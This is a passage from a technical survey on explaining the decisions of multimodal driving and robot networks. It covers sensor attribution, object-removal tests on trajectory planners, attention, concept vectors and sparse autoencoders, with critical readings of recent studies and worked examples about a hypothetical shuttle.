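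**The bias term** takes only the network's constants as input, yet Park and colleagues found that it could partly detect vehicles by itself. They explain that the constants pass through activations whose ratios come from the full run. Those ratios depend on what both sensors measured, so the bias contains information about the scene that LMD can't assign to either sensor. An engineer should therefore check the bias at the pedestrian's position before comparing the sensors. If it is larger than either sensor's part, the split explains little.

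**Attention layers** resist the split because they multiply numbers that may come from different sensors. If one number is the sum of 2 from the camera and 1 from the LiDAR, and the other is the sum of 3 and 1, the product is

$$(2+1)(3+1) = \underbrace{2\cdot 3}_{\text{camera}} + \underbrace{1\cdot 1}_{\text{LiDAR}} + \underbrace{2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 3}_{\text{mixed}} = 12$$

Five of the 12 terms are mixed and belong to neither sensor. LMD adds them to the bias. On CRN, which fuses camera and radar with attention, LMD again achieved correlations of 1.00 for the untouched sensor and 0.06 for the replaced radar. These correlations don't measure how much of the output was in the mixed terms, and Park and colleagues leave that question to future work. The question matters for the shuttle because networks that read text consist mostly of attention layers.

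### Adding text

The best-known method for comparing an image with text is MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, designed to find out whether networks that take both really use both. It computes a Shapley value for every text token and image patch, ignores the signs, and adds up the sizes for each modality:

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

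Earlier studies removed the image and measured how much accuracy fell. This method can miss the image's effect on wrong answers. If a network answers wrongly both with and without the image, accuracy doesn't change, even if something in the image caused the error. Using MM-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank found that, of six networks, one used images and text about equally, one relied more on images, and the other four, all versions of a third design, relied more on text.

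To balance the counts, they divided the image into about as many patches as there were text tokens, usually 16. The shuttle's four-word instruction would give four patches of half a million pixels each, and the pedestrian and the van would probably share one. They also used different baselines, a neutral placeholder for text and black for images, so the shares partly reflect how much each replacement disturbs the network.

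Later methods extended this approach to networks that write text, computing a separate set of Shapley values for each generated token. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) applied it to programs that recognise speech from sound and lip movements.

Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, object that scores without signs don't show the direction in which an input pushes the answer. They look for one particular fault, in which a network sees a banana that isn't yellow but answers "yellow" because bananas usually are. Their value function compares the network's answer with the one it gives from the text alone:

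$$v(S) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_{\varnothing}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_S)$$

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, $p_{\text{text}}$ holds the answer probabilities from the text alone, and $p_S$ holds those with only the parts in $S$ present. A part with a positive score moves the answer towards the text-only answer. The method groups image patches into larger parts and averages the signed scores within each modality, because the numbers of parts differ. The final measure is high if the text moves the answer towards the text-only answer and the image does little to move it away.

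They pooled the answers of nine networks and sorted them into ten groups by this measure. Accuracy was 96% in the group with the lowest values and 15% in the group with the highest. The benchmark is designed to expose answers based on expectation, so the link between this measure and accuracy may be weaker on ordinary questions. They also trained a small network that predicts the Shapley values 187 times faster than KernelSHAP.

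The measure doesn't count an image's contribution when the image confirms what the text suggests. If the instruction is "stop at the crossing" and the camera shows a crossing, the measure doesn't show whether the shuttle's network used the image or would have stopped anyway. To find out, an engineer would need to run the network again with an image of an open road.

### Images, text and point clouds together

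Some networks take all three inputs. *PIT-QMM* (2025) describes one that rates the quality of a point cloud from the points, images of it and a written prompt. *The Point, the Vision and the Text* (2025) compared the inputs' usefulness by testing language models on questions about 3D scenes with six combinations of the three. In *PIF-3D* (2026), which finds 3D shapes that match a written description, a version with only images did much better than one with only points.

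These comparisons measure overall performance and don't explain single outputs. *PIF-3D* also trained its image-only and point-only versions separately. Park and colleagues warn against using a comparison of separately trained networks as an explanation. If a network with camera and radar detects a car that a camera-only network misses, the radar may not be the reason, because the two networks learned from different inputs and may use the camera differently.

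None of the attribution methods above was tested on all three inputs together. LMD handles camera, radar and LiDAR but not text, while MM-SHAP and its successors handle text with images, video or sound. Kim and Park use an instruction and two cameras but no point cloud. Parcalabescu and Frank note that their method extends to any number of modalities, and Pollard and Wray list 3D data as future work.

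Eight runs are enough to fill the gap if each of the three inputs counts as one part. Suppose the shuttle's braking score is 0.9 if it has the instruction and at least one working sensor, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are then 0.6 for the instruction and 0.15 each for the camera and the LiDAR. The eight runs show that losing one sensor doesn't change the score but losing both stops the shuttle from braking, so the sensors matter more than their low values could suggest. Dividing the credit further, among pixels, points and words, brings back the problem of counts.

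### What an absent sensor looks like

Every sensor-level score depends on what replaces the missing data. For the shuttle's LiDAR, there are at least four choices.

| Stand-in | What the network receives | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Empty scan | No returns, which may resemble open space | Does the shuttle cope if the LiDAR stops sending data? |
| Average features from many scenes | A blurred, typical scene | What did this scan add to what the network would expect? |
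| Scan from another scene | Realistic data that contradict the image | What does the network do when the sensors disagree? |
| Recording of a real fault | Missing or false returns, for example from fog | Does the shuttle still detect her with this fault? |

Setting the LiDAR's features on the bird's-eye-view map to zero differs from giving the network an empty scan, because the layers before the map contain constant terms that usually turn an empty scan into nonzero features. Averaging scans works only on features or on a fixed grid, because the points in two scans have no matching order.

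To measure how much the choice of replacement matters, Kim and Park replaced the robot's camera images with an average image, plain grey, a blurred copy or random noise. For each pair of these replacements, the rankings of the inputs had a correlation between 0.73 and 0.82. They seem to have kept the same replacements for the instruction and the position readings, which would raise the agreement. They advise relying on the rankings rather than the sizes of the scores, but a ranking can't show whether losing a sensor is harmless.

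The best stand-in for a missing sensor also depends on how the network was trained. Liu and colleagues mention detectors such as UniBEV that can work with different subsets of their sensors, and some developers train for this by leaving out sensors at random. For a detector trained this way, the best stand-in is whatever represented a missing sensor during training. For any other network, the stand-in is unfamiliar and may itself lower the score, as a grey square in an image can.

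A safety case needs the fourth choice, because a faulty sensor often keeps sending data. A dirty lens produces a blurred image rather than a black one, and fog might leave the LiDAR with 4 of the pedestrian's 14 points and add false ones in front of her. A network that works with an empty scan may still make errors with a corrupted one. Supporting the claim that the shuttle can detect pedestrians without its LiDAR therefore requires running the network on recorded or carefully simulated LiDAR faults, with the camera image unchanged.

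## Decisions about the whole scene: braking and trajectories

A braking command is a single number, so an engineer can attribute it in the same way as a class score. But many driving networks plan a trajectory, a curve that gives the vehicle's position at regular intervals over the next few seconds. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1. The network takes 16 images, the latest four from each of four cameras, and the vehicle's own motion over the past 1.6 seconds. It plans 64 positions, one for every tenth of a second.

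The model randomly samples the words of its written reasoning and starts each trajectory from random accelerations and curvatures, which it refines in ten rounds. Two runs on the same images can therefore produce different trajectories. A trajectory also depends on many objects at once, so there may be no single object that explains it.

### Turning a change of path into a number

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, measure an object's influence by removing it from the image and comparing the trajectories before and after. They sample $K$ trajectories for each image and average them point by point. With $p_{k,t}$ for the position at step $t$ in sample $k$, the average deviation (AD) and final deviation (FD) are

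$$\bar p_t = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{k,t}, \qquad \mathrm{AD} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\bar p_t^{\,\text{edited}} - \bar p_t^{\,\text{original}}\big\|, \qquad \mathrm{FD} = \big\|\bar p_T^{\,\text{edited}} - \bar p_T^{\,\text{original}}\big\|$$

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 5 metres per second and brakes for the pedestrian at 2 metres per second squared. It stops after 6.25 metres. Without her it would travel 32 metres in 6.4 seconds, so removing her gives an FD of about 25.8 metres and an AD of about 10.6 metres. If the shuttle instead steered half a metre around her, the AD would be at most about 0.5 metres, although steering might matter just as much for her safety.

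Neither measure has a sign, so an engineer can't tell from them whether removing an object made the vehicle faster or slower. Averaging can also hide a change completely. If half the sampled trajectories pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average goes straight through it. If removing the obstacle then makes every trajectory go straight, the AD would be zero.

### Removing objects from 210 scenes

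Panda and colleagues used nuScenes, the driving dataset on which Park and colleagues tested their sensor decomposition. For each of 210 scenes, they chose the front-camera image with the most objects. They then used an image-editing model to remove one object at a time and fill in a plausible background, producing 3,062 edited images. They ran Alpamayo 1 on all of these images with three random seeds.

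| Removed object | Number | Mean AD (m) | Mean FD (m) | Scenes where it had the highest AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 1.889 | 9 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 1.454 | 0 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 1.419 | 30 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 1.399 | 41 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 1.318 | 48 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.984 | 78 |

Traffic lights had more influence than cars or people, though they cover few pixels. Removing a red light moved the trajectory by 0.758 metres on average, and removing a green one moved it by 0.229 metres, as one would expect if the network uses the lights. However, the colour was clear for only 119 of the 531 lights, and any edit may easily make a vehicle waiting at a red light drive off. Removing an irrelevant object from the same red-light scenes would test whether any edit has this effect.

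The results for single objects are much less stable. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank within their scene across all three seeds. Of the objects in the top three, 39.7% stayed there. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object, but randomness in the trajectories could produce the same instability. The ranks still contain some information. In a scene with 15 objects, which is about average, random ranking would give 0.4% of objects the same rank all three times, and an object's best and worst ranks would be about 7.5 places apart, compared with the 4.7 observed.

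Some rankings were strange. A tennis racket was the most influential object in one scene, and a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the vehicle's path.

Panda and colleagues also found that removing an object brought the best of the sampled trajectories closer to the recorded human drive for 49.3% of the 2,975 objects. They take this as a sign that the model isn't simply tracking the most safety-critical object. But random shifts would bring the trajectory closer about half the time, and with this many objects, 49.3% is statistically indistinguishable from half. The recorded drive is also only one of many acceptable ones, so moving away from it isn't necessarily an error.

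### Following a removed object through the layers

Panda and colleagues compared Alpamayo 1's activations for the original and edited images to find out where in the model a removal has an effect. They measured the difference as 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is zero if two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

In the vision encoder, which processes the images first, the difference at the removed object's position was about $-10^{-7}$. The researchers take the negative values to mean that the painted-in region is more self-consistent than the original. But this measure can't be negative, and $10^{-7}$ is about the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Replacing a bus with road should change the encoder's numbers noticeably, so the program may have compared the wrong positions.

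In the language model, the differences stayed flat up to layer 15. By layer 35 they had grown to about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks, but stayed near zero for cars. Panda and colleagues then split the removals at the median change in the last token before the trajectory-planning module, and at the median change in the best trajectory's error.

| | Small change in error | Large change in error |
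|---|---|---|
| **Small change in the token** | 33.1% ("transparent") | 16.9% ("silent") |
| **Large change in the token** | 16.9% ("decoupled") | 33.0% ("coupled") |

If the token had no connection with the output, each cell would hold about 25%, so the two are connected, but only weakly. An edit can produce a "silent" case, affecting the trajectory without changing the last token, because the trajectory module also reads the language model's stored results for the images. Random variation in the trajectories would also put some removals in the "silent" cell.

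Panda and colleagues call the trajectory module an amplifier because its internal differences were typically 47 to 106 times larger than the difference at the token. But dividing by a number close to zero gives a large ratio regardless, and the ratio doesn't measure amplification if the module also gets information from sources other than the token.

Comparing activations shows where two runs differ, but not which differences affect the driving. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, tested the link between activations and driving on a small planner with one camera. They added pedestrians or stop signs to images, or turned green lights red, and recorded which internal features responded. They also amplified each feature and measured the change in braking. The two measurements agreed in direction in 61% of cases, with a correlation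 of only 0.172. A feature's response to a pedestrian is therefore weak evidence that the feature makes the planner brake.

### Does a shifted path identify the cause?

There are four problems with concluding that an object caused the decision just because removing it shifts the path.

**Sampling noise** can shift the path even when the image isn't edited. Panda and colleagues don't report how much repeated runs on the same unedited image differ, so a reader can't tell which deviations are larger than chance would produce. If sampled trajectories varied along the road with a standard deviation of 1 metre, two independent averages of six samples would differ by about 0.46 metres, the same as the mean AD for people. Averaging over many objects doesn't cancel this noise, because AD is never negative.

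Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, did measure a noise level for PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of objects instead of images. Changing the order of the list should make no difference, but it did change the plans slightly. In 99% of cases the planned speed changed by no more than 2.0 metres a second and the path by no more than 1.5 metres. They count an object as relevant only if removing it has a larger effect:

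$$R = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\mathrm{ADE}}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right) > 1$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the change in planned speed and ADE is the average distance between the two paths. These limits apply only to PlanT, but an equivalent test for Alpamayo would be easy to run.

Using the same random numbers before and after an edit, as Manalu and colleagues did, removes part of the noise. Even then, a tiny change in the image can alter one word in the reasoning and lead to a different trajectory.

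**Overlapping causes** can hide each other. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, describe a vehicle that waits at a T-junction for two approaching cars. Removing either car changes nothing because the other still blocks the way, so both look irrelevant. They instead add each car to an empty road, where either one makes the vehicle stop. But adding objects fails when they matter only in combination:

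| Why the shuttle stops | Remove one object | Add one object to an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two approaching cars is enough | Neither seems to matter | Both matter |
| A van blocks the lane, and an oncoming car prevents passing | Both matter | Neither seems to matter |

An engineer therefore needs to run both tests, and sometimes to test combinations of objects. With 15 objects, testing every combination takes 32,768 edited scenes, while removing each pair in turn takes only 105.

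The theory of actual causality has a score for such cases, the degree of responsibility, usually defined as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes after which removing the object would alter the outcome. Each car at the junction scores 1/2. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, apply the theory to a car controlled by a neural network. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses degrees of responsibility to avoid an exact search, which quickly becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows.

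**Inpainting errors** can leave traces of an object or add new content. Manalu and colleagues had five people rate the results of three editing tools and chose the best one, which also removed shadows and reflections. They checked the edits by hand and excluded flawed ones, such as one where a removed vehicle's red tail-light glare was still visible. After these edits, the models' written reasoning no longer cited the removed object, though the trajectory didn't always follow the new reasoning.

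Larger edits may also disturb a network more. In Panda and colleagues' scenes, the top-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average and the second-ranked ones 13,932. Large objects are often close to the vehicle and important, but the size of the edit could contribute. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, subtracts the effect of changing a control region of equal area elsewhere. For the shuttle, the corrected effect would be

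$$\mathrm{AD}(\text{pedestrian removed}) - \mathrm{AD}(\text{equal area of background repainted})$$

This also subtracts much of the sampling noise if the engineer averages both terms over many seeds. She has to remove the pedestrian's 14 laser points too, or the data from the sensors will be inconsistent.

The Alpamayo 1 study shows only a limited amount about normal driving because it used reduced input. The model expects a short sequence of images from four cameras, but Panda and colleagues gave it one still image and set the other cameras to zero. This isolates the effect of one edit, but a still image doesn't show how fast a pedestrian is walking, and may not show in which direction. That could explain why someone who had already crossed ranked above someone stepping out. The model may also rely more on the front image when it has no images from the other cameras.

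The averages for red and green lights are plausible evidence about the model under these conditions, but the ranking of objects in a single scene is too unstable for an accident investigator to use in determining what caused a manoeuvre.

### Attention as an explanation of driving

Attention weights take much less computation than removal, because the network computes them anyway. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested whether they identify the objects that matter to PlanT 2.0. They ranked the objects in more than 80,000 simulated scenes by attention and counted every object above the first large drop as highlighted. The table shows results for the weights added up over all layers.

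| Road | Relevant object highlighted, if there is one | Share highlighted, if there are two | Highlighted object is relevant, if only one is highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | – | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Single lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The last column uses a stricter definition of a drop, so no single setting achieves all these figures. Attention mostly picks out the vehicle directly ahead, possibly because PlanT learned from a program that sets its speed based on that vehicle. In one intersection scene, attention highlighted a car that was leaving but missed one crossing the planned path.

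The low figures in the last column may exaggerate the problem. An object that changes the planned speed by 1.9 metres a second counts as irrelevant. Two overlapping causes also count as irrelevant, because the reference removes one object at a time. But overlapping causes can't explain why attention missed about half of the relevant objects in scenes that had two. An engineer can use attention to choose which objects to remove first, but shouldn't treat attention itself as the result.

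Other developers train networks to produce clearer maps. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) penalise internal feature maps that highlight the same regions, which makes the maps sparser and more distinct. In simulation, their network also committed fewer traffic infractions than the one it was based on. They evaluate the maps partly by overlap with known objects, which, like pointing accuracy, doesn't measure faithfulness.

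Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model*, combine attention with a list of 21 possible reasons, such as "traffic light is green". The part of the model that selects reasons takes the chosen action as an input, so that it explains the network's actual decision. Their Joint F1 score gives credit only if both the action and the reason match human annotations. However, the selected reason, like a sentence written alongside the action, may not be why the network chose that action.

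### Joining the explanations of separate stages

A modular system divides driving into stages. Perception finds the objects, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses the vehicle's movement. An end-to-end network maps sensor data to a trajectory or control command without requiring separate stages. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that errors are easier to trace in a modular system but accumulate from one stage to the next. Even good explanations of every stage may not explain the final decision.

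Suppose the shuttle has three stages and drives on although the pedestrian is about to step out. She is 0.8 metres from the kerb, but the detector places her at 1.1 metres, which is within its permitted error of 0.3 metres. The predictor estimates her chance of entering the road as $1 - d/2$, where $d$ is her distance from the kerb in metres, and the planner brakes if the chance is at least 50%.

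| Stage | Output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | A pedestrian 1.1 m from the kerb | Her head and arm raised the "pedestrian" score |
| Predictor | 45% chance that she enters the road | She is more than a metre from the kerb |
| Planner | Drive on | The chance is below 50% |

Every explanation is faithful to its own stage, and every stage meets its specification. But the chance would have been 60% at the true distance, and the shuttle would have braked. The detector's explanation covers the class score, but the failure came from the distance estimate. An engineer needs to explain that estimate instead, and might find that it was wrong because the van hid the pedestrian's feet.

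She can find the right number by testing the stages together. Replacing the detector's distance with the true one makes the shuttle brake, while replacing its class score with 100% changes nothing. Gradients wouldn't reveal this, because the planner's decision doesn't respond to very small changes at 45%. The replacement test also shows that the specification is wrong for this decision. The shuttle drives on whenever the detector places the person more than 1 metre from the kerb, so here an error of just over 0.2 metres is enough to keep it from braking.

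Tests that bypass a stage need similar care. Lusvarghi and colleagues fed the true positions of objects directly into the planning stage of Autoware, an open-source driving system. Their test shows which objects affect the planner's decisions, including objects that Autoware's detector might have missed.

An end-to-end network has no distance or probability for the engineer to replace. If she removes the pedestrian and the trajectory stays the same, she learns only that the pedestrian had no detectable influence in that scene, which restates the failure. She learns more by removing the van and painting in the pedestrian's hidden body. If the shuttle then brakes, the pedestrian's partial visibility probably mattered, but the network may have either missed the pedestrian or registered her and judged that she would wait. Some end-to-end networks also output a map of occupied space or predicted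 movements, which can help distinguish these cases. The engineer would still have to change the internal features behind that map and see whether the trajectory changes, because the planner may not use them.

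## From single cases to the whole model

An explanation of one braking decision covers one scene, but the shuttle's safety case has to cover every scene in its operational design domain. Researchers have tried to describe the whole model in four ways: combining many local explanations, generating an input that strongly activates one output, looking for a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to a human concept, and splitting those activations into many rarely active features. With all four methods, someone still has to generalise from the inputs that were examined.

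### Adding up local scores

Two cars never have matching laser points, so an analyst can't average their scores point by point. You, Xu and Demetriou (2026), in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, get round this by moving every car into a common frame. For each car, their program does the following:

1. It gathers the points on and around the car at one corner of the surrounding region, then moves them to their true positions in 25 steps. The rest of the scan stays in place.
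2. At each step it runs the detector and keeps the gradient of the detection that best overlaps the car. As in integrated gradients, the collected gradients give each point a score.
3. It converts the points to the coordinates of the car's own box, seen from above, and adds up the scores in each cell of a 64 by 32 grid.
4. It adds the grids of all the cars together.

Such maps were made for two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND, using cars 5 to 8 metres in front of the vehicle in the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes. The highest totals were along the edges of the box, and some cells in the middle had negative totals. PointPillars relied most on the left corner, while the map for SECOND had an L shape along two edges.

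These maps are sums, so a cell can get a high total because many laser points fall in it. A scanner captures at most two adjacent sides of a car, which form an L. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect where the points were. Dividing each total by the number of points in the cell would help separate this effect from the rest of the pattern.

Positive and negative scores can cancel out across scenes, as they can across the parts of one input, so an engineer should also look at the spread of the scores.

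You et al. also merged the maps of different detectors and datasets. They consider the result more representative because it strengthens common areas and weakens uncommon ones. But a map merged from two detectors does not describe either one, and the uncommon areas may be the interesting ones for a safety case.

### An average that fits no distance

Cao and colleagues show how much information a pooled average can leave out. They ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately on the same scenes and labelled about 400,000 objects according to whether both detectors, only one or neither found them. They then trained a set of decision trees to predict this label from an object's distance, direction, visibility, category, box volume and number of laser points. Shapley values showed which attributes the trees relied on.

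The table gives their results for nuScenes, which supplied 187,544 of the objects. The share is the proportion of total attribution in each distance band that belongs to the leading attribute.

| Distance | Leading attribute | Share | Objects that both detectors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | Laser point count | 0.36 | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | Category | 0.23 | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | Box volume | 0.34 | 35.2% |
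| Over 50 m | Distance | 0.40 | 58.3% |
| All objects pooled | Point count, then distance, then category | – | 31.2% |

The pooled ranking differs from the ranking in every distance band. Distance ranks second in the pooled data but fourth among objects within 10 metres. Box volume ranks first between 30 and 50 metres but isn't in the pooled top three.

The two calculations differ in what they compare each object with. For a simple weighted sum, the Shapley value of attribute $k$ is

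$$\phi_k = w_k\,(x_k - \bar x_k)$$

where $w_k$ is its weight, $x_k$ its value and $\bar x_k$ its average over the reference objects. Suppose a pedestrian is 5 metres away. If the average distance of all objects is 30 metres, her distance gets a score of −25 times the weight. Compared only with objects in her own band, whose average might be 7 metres, it gets −2 times the weight. The model is the same in both cases. The pooled score mostly reflects that near objects are easier to detect than far ones, which is true but doesn't help explain why one near pedestrian was missed and another wasn't.

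Some of the reordering may come from the bands themselves, because an attribute's share reflects only differences within a band. This is why direction's share fell from 0.07–0.12 to 0.03–0.07 when Cao and colleagues also divided the objects by direction. The last band has no upper limit, so distance can vary more there than in the first. Moving the boundaries didn't change the order of the leading attributes, but the last band was always open-ended.

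The study explains a model of when two detectors disagree, but not how either detector works inside or how a fusion network weighs its sensors. The trees were poor at predicting which objects only the camera would find, with an F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms, and is 1 at best) of 0.45, against 0.81 for objects that both detectors missed. The data contain no information about weather or lighting, and the labels cover missed objects but not false detections. Cao and colleagues turned the reliability patterns into a map that improved three of four fusion detectors by a statistically significant amount. This shows that the patterns are useful to such networks, but not how the networks worked without the map.

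### Generating an input for a class

An engineer can also ask what the network's ideal pedestrian looks like. Activation maximisation searches for the input $x$ with the highest score $f_c(x)$ for a class $c$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f_c(x)$$

An unrestricted search usually ends at an input that the network scores very highly and no person would recognise. Tan (2024), in *DAM*, restricts the search for point clouds with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic object in many small steps. At every step, the program pushes the points towards a higher class score:

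$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu_t + s\,\Sigma_t \nabla_{x_t} \log F_c(x_t),\ \Sigma_t\big)$$

The diffusion model alone would move the points to around $\mu_t$, with random variation $\Sigma_t$. $F_c$ is the classifier's probability for the class, and $s$ sets how strongly the classifier's gradient shifts the points. The classifier was not trained on clouds that are mostly noise, so its gradients would be unreliable in the early steps. A copy of the classifier, trained further on noisy clouds, therefore guides those steps, and the original gradually replaces it.

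Tan applied the method to PointNet and three other classifiers of single CAD objects. Generating one object took about 12 seconds, compared with 48 to 459 seconds for three earlier methods.

The program can also collect the classifier's gradients during generation to show which points mattered. On the generated airplanes, the tips of the nose, wings and tail scored highest, for networks trained on either of two datasets. Each score is a point's average gradient multiplied by the total distance it moved, which gives the true change in output only if the points move evenly along straight lines. A diffusion model moves them along irregular paths, so these scores, unlike ordinary integrated gradients, need not add up to the change in output.

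A larger problem is that the generated object depends on the diffusion model as well as the classifier. The diffusion model is trained with class labels, so it might generate one of ModelNet40's sword-carrying people even if swords had no effect on the classifier. Tan's evaluation scores objects partly on their resemblance to real ones, which a good diffusion model achieves by itself. A useful control would be to generate objects from the same noise without the push, since only the difference between the two sets can be due to the classifier.

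### Concept vectors

Someone still has to interpret a generated pedestrian, whereas with a concept vector the analyst chooses the concept first. Schwalbe lists the kinds of image concepts researchers have used, such as weather, whole objects, body parts, materials and colours. Body parts are especially useful for a pedestrian detector because the detector doesn't output them.

To find the vector for "leg", the analyst collects images with and without legs, runs them through the network up to a chosen layer, and records the activations $h$. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its weights form the concept vector $v$, which points from "no leg" towards "leg". The effect of the concept on an output $f$ is

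$$S = v \cdot \nabla_h f$$

This is the rate at which the output changes as the activations move in the direction of the concept. In a layer with two numbers, if the "leg" direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the gradient of the "pedestrian" score is $(2, -1)$, this rate is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so more "leg" would raise the score.

In a detector, the gradient starts from the class score of one box. When the detector misses an object, *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) uses the raw candidate box nearest to that object, as Padmanabhan and colleagues did for heatmaps.

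Schwalbe calls concept analysis global because it applies the same vector to every input, whereas a heatmap explains only one. Although the vector is fixed, the gradient in the formula depends on the scene, so the concept "leg" may raise the detector's score for one pedestrian and lower it for another. A claim about the whole detector therefore needs a statistic over many pedestrians, such as the share for whom the effect is positive.

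Mikriukov and colleagues tested whether the concept vectors are stable. They calculated vectors for "head", "torso" and "legs" 15 times in each of three image detectors. They then multiplied a measure of how well the vectors separated their concept from the others by a measure of how similar the 15 vectors for each concept were. The highest possible score is 1.

| Detector | Full vectors, best layer | Vectors averaged over image positions, best layer |
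|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| SSD | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Averaging over positions makes the vectors much more stable, but they then indicate only whether legs are present, not where they are. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 example images per concept.

Another check compared the effects computed from plain gradients with those from gradients averaged over 50 noisy copies of the image. In YOLOv5, the sign of the effect agreed in at least 91% of cases in every layer tested, while its size changed by up to about 30% in the early layers. So in up to 9% of cases, an engineer could conclude that legs counted for a detection using one type of gradient and against it using the other.

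The conditions were favourable because the example images were body parts cut out from people who covered at least 20,000 pixels and placed on a background of random noise. A pedestrian of 40 by 120 pixels covers less than a quarter of that area. Even a perfectly stable vector can represent something other than its label.

### Testing one detection against a concept

Motzkus and colleagues examined what such concept vectors represent. They ran relevance propagation backwards from one detection to the layer with the concept vector, kept only the relevance in the vector's direction, and continued to the image. The resulting heatmap shows where the detector found and used the concept.

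When images were sorted by how strongly the "wheel" vector contributed, those with similar contributions showed similar types of vehicle, with wheels of similar size and orientation. The vector seemed to represent one kind of picture of a wheel more than the general concept. Three ways of calculating the vector also gave clearly different heatmaps, and none was best for every concept. A developer who finds that the "leg" vector has no effect on a missed pedestrian therefore can't conclude that the detector didn't use her legs, because the vector may represent only the legs of people walking in full view.

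The method is better at finding unwanted cues. For some detections of a "person", it highlighted a nearby surfboard, skis or stop sign. If the shuttle's detector used stop signs as evidence for people, it might detect people less reliably at crossings without one. The heatmaps only give reason to suspect this, but an engineer can test it by painting out the sign and checking whether the detector's score for the person falls.

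Concept vectors also work in networks that read text. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for directions that represent a robot's state and actions, such as its movement along one axis. They define a feature as observable only if a single function of the activations gives its value for every input. This is a strict definition of a global explanation, and they acknowledge that no real feature meets it exactly. Their function is linear:

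$$\hat\xi = W^{\top} x + b$$

Here $x$ is the layer's average activation over all tokens, from images, text and the robot's own position readings. They can also use $W$ to steer the robot. If the predicted value exceeds a permitted maximum $\xi_{\max}$, the program adds the smallest shift that brings it back:

$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\|W\|^2}$$

For example, suppose $W = (3, 4)$, the predicted speed is 0.9 and the limit is 0.5. The shift is then $(-0.048, -0.064)$, which lowers the prediction by 0.4. The robot won't necessarily slow down by that amount, since the prediction may only correlate with its speed. In a simulator and on a real robot, the shifts kept the model π0.5 within its limits more often, and it still completed its tasks. This is better evidence that the direction affects the robot's behavior than an accurate prediction would be.

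### Sparse autoencoders

A concept vector can only reveal concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no list. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a much longer list $z$, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. The idea is that a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many of them. If only a few entries can be active at once, each entry, or feature, may come to represent one concept, which the analyst then has to identify.

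In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and on OpenVLA, an older robot model. For OpenVLA, they converted each set of 4,096 activations into 32,768 features, of which about 64 were active. To check that nothing important was lost, they let the robot act on activations rebuilt from the features.

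| Part of the model | Variation reproduced | Success with original activations | Success with rebuilt ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, vision-language model, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

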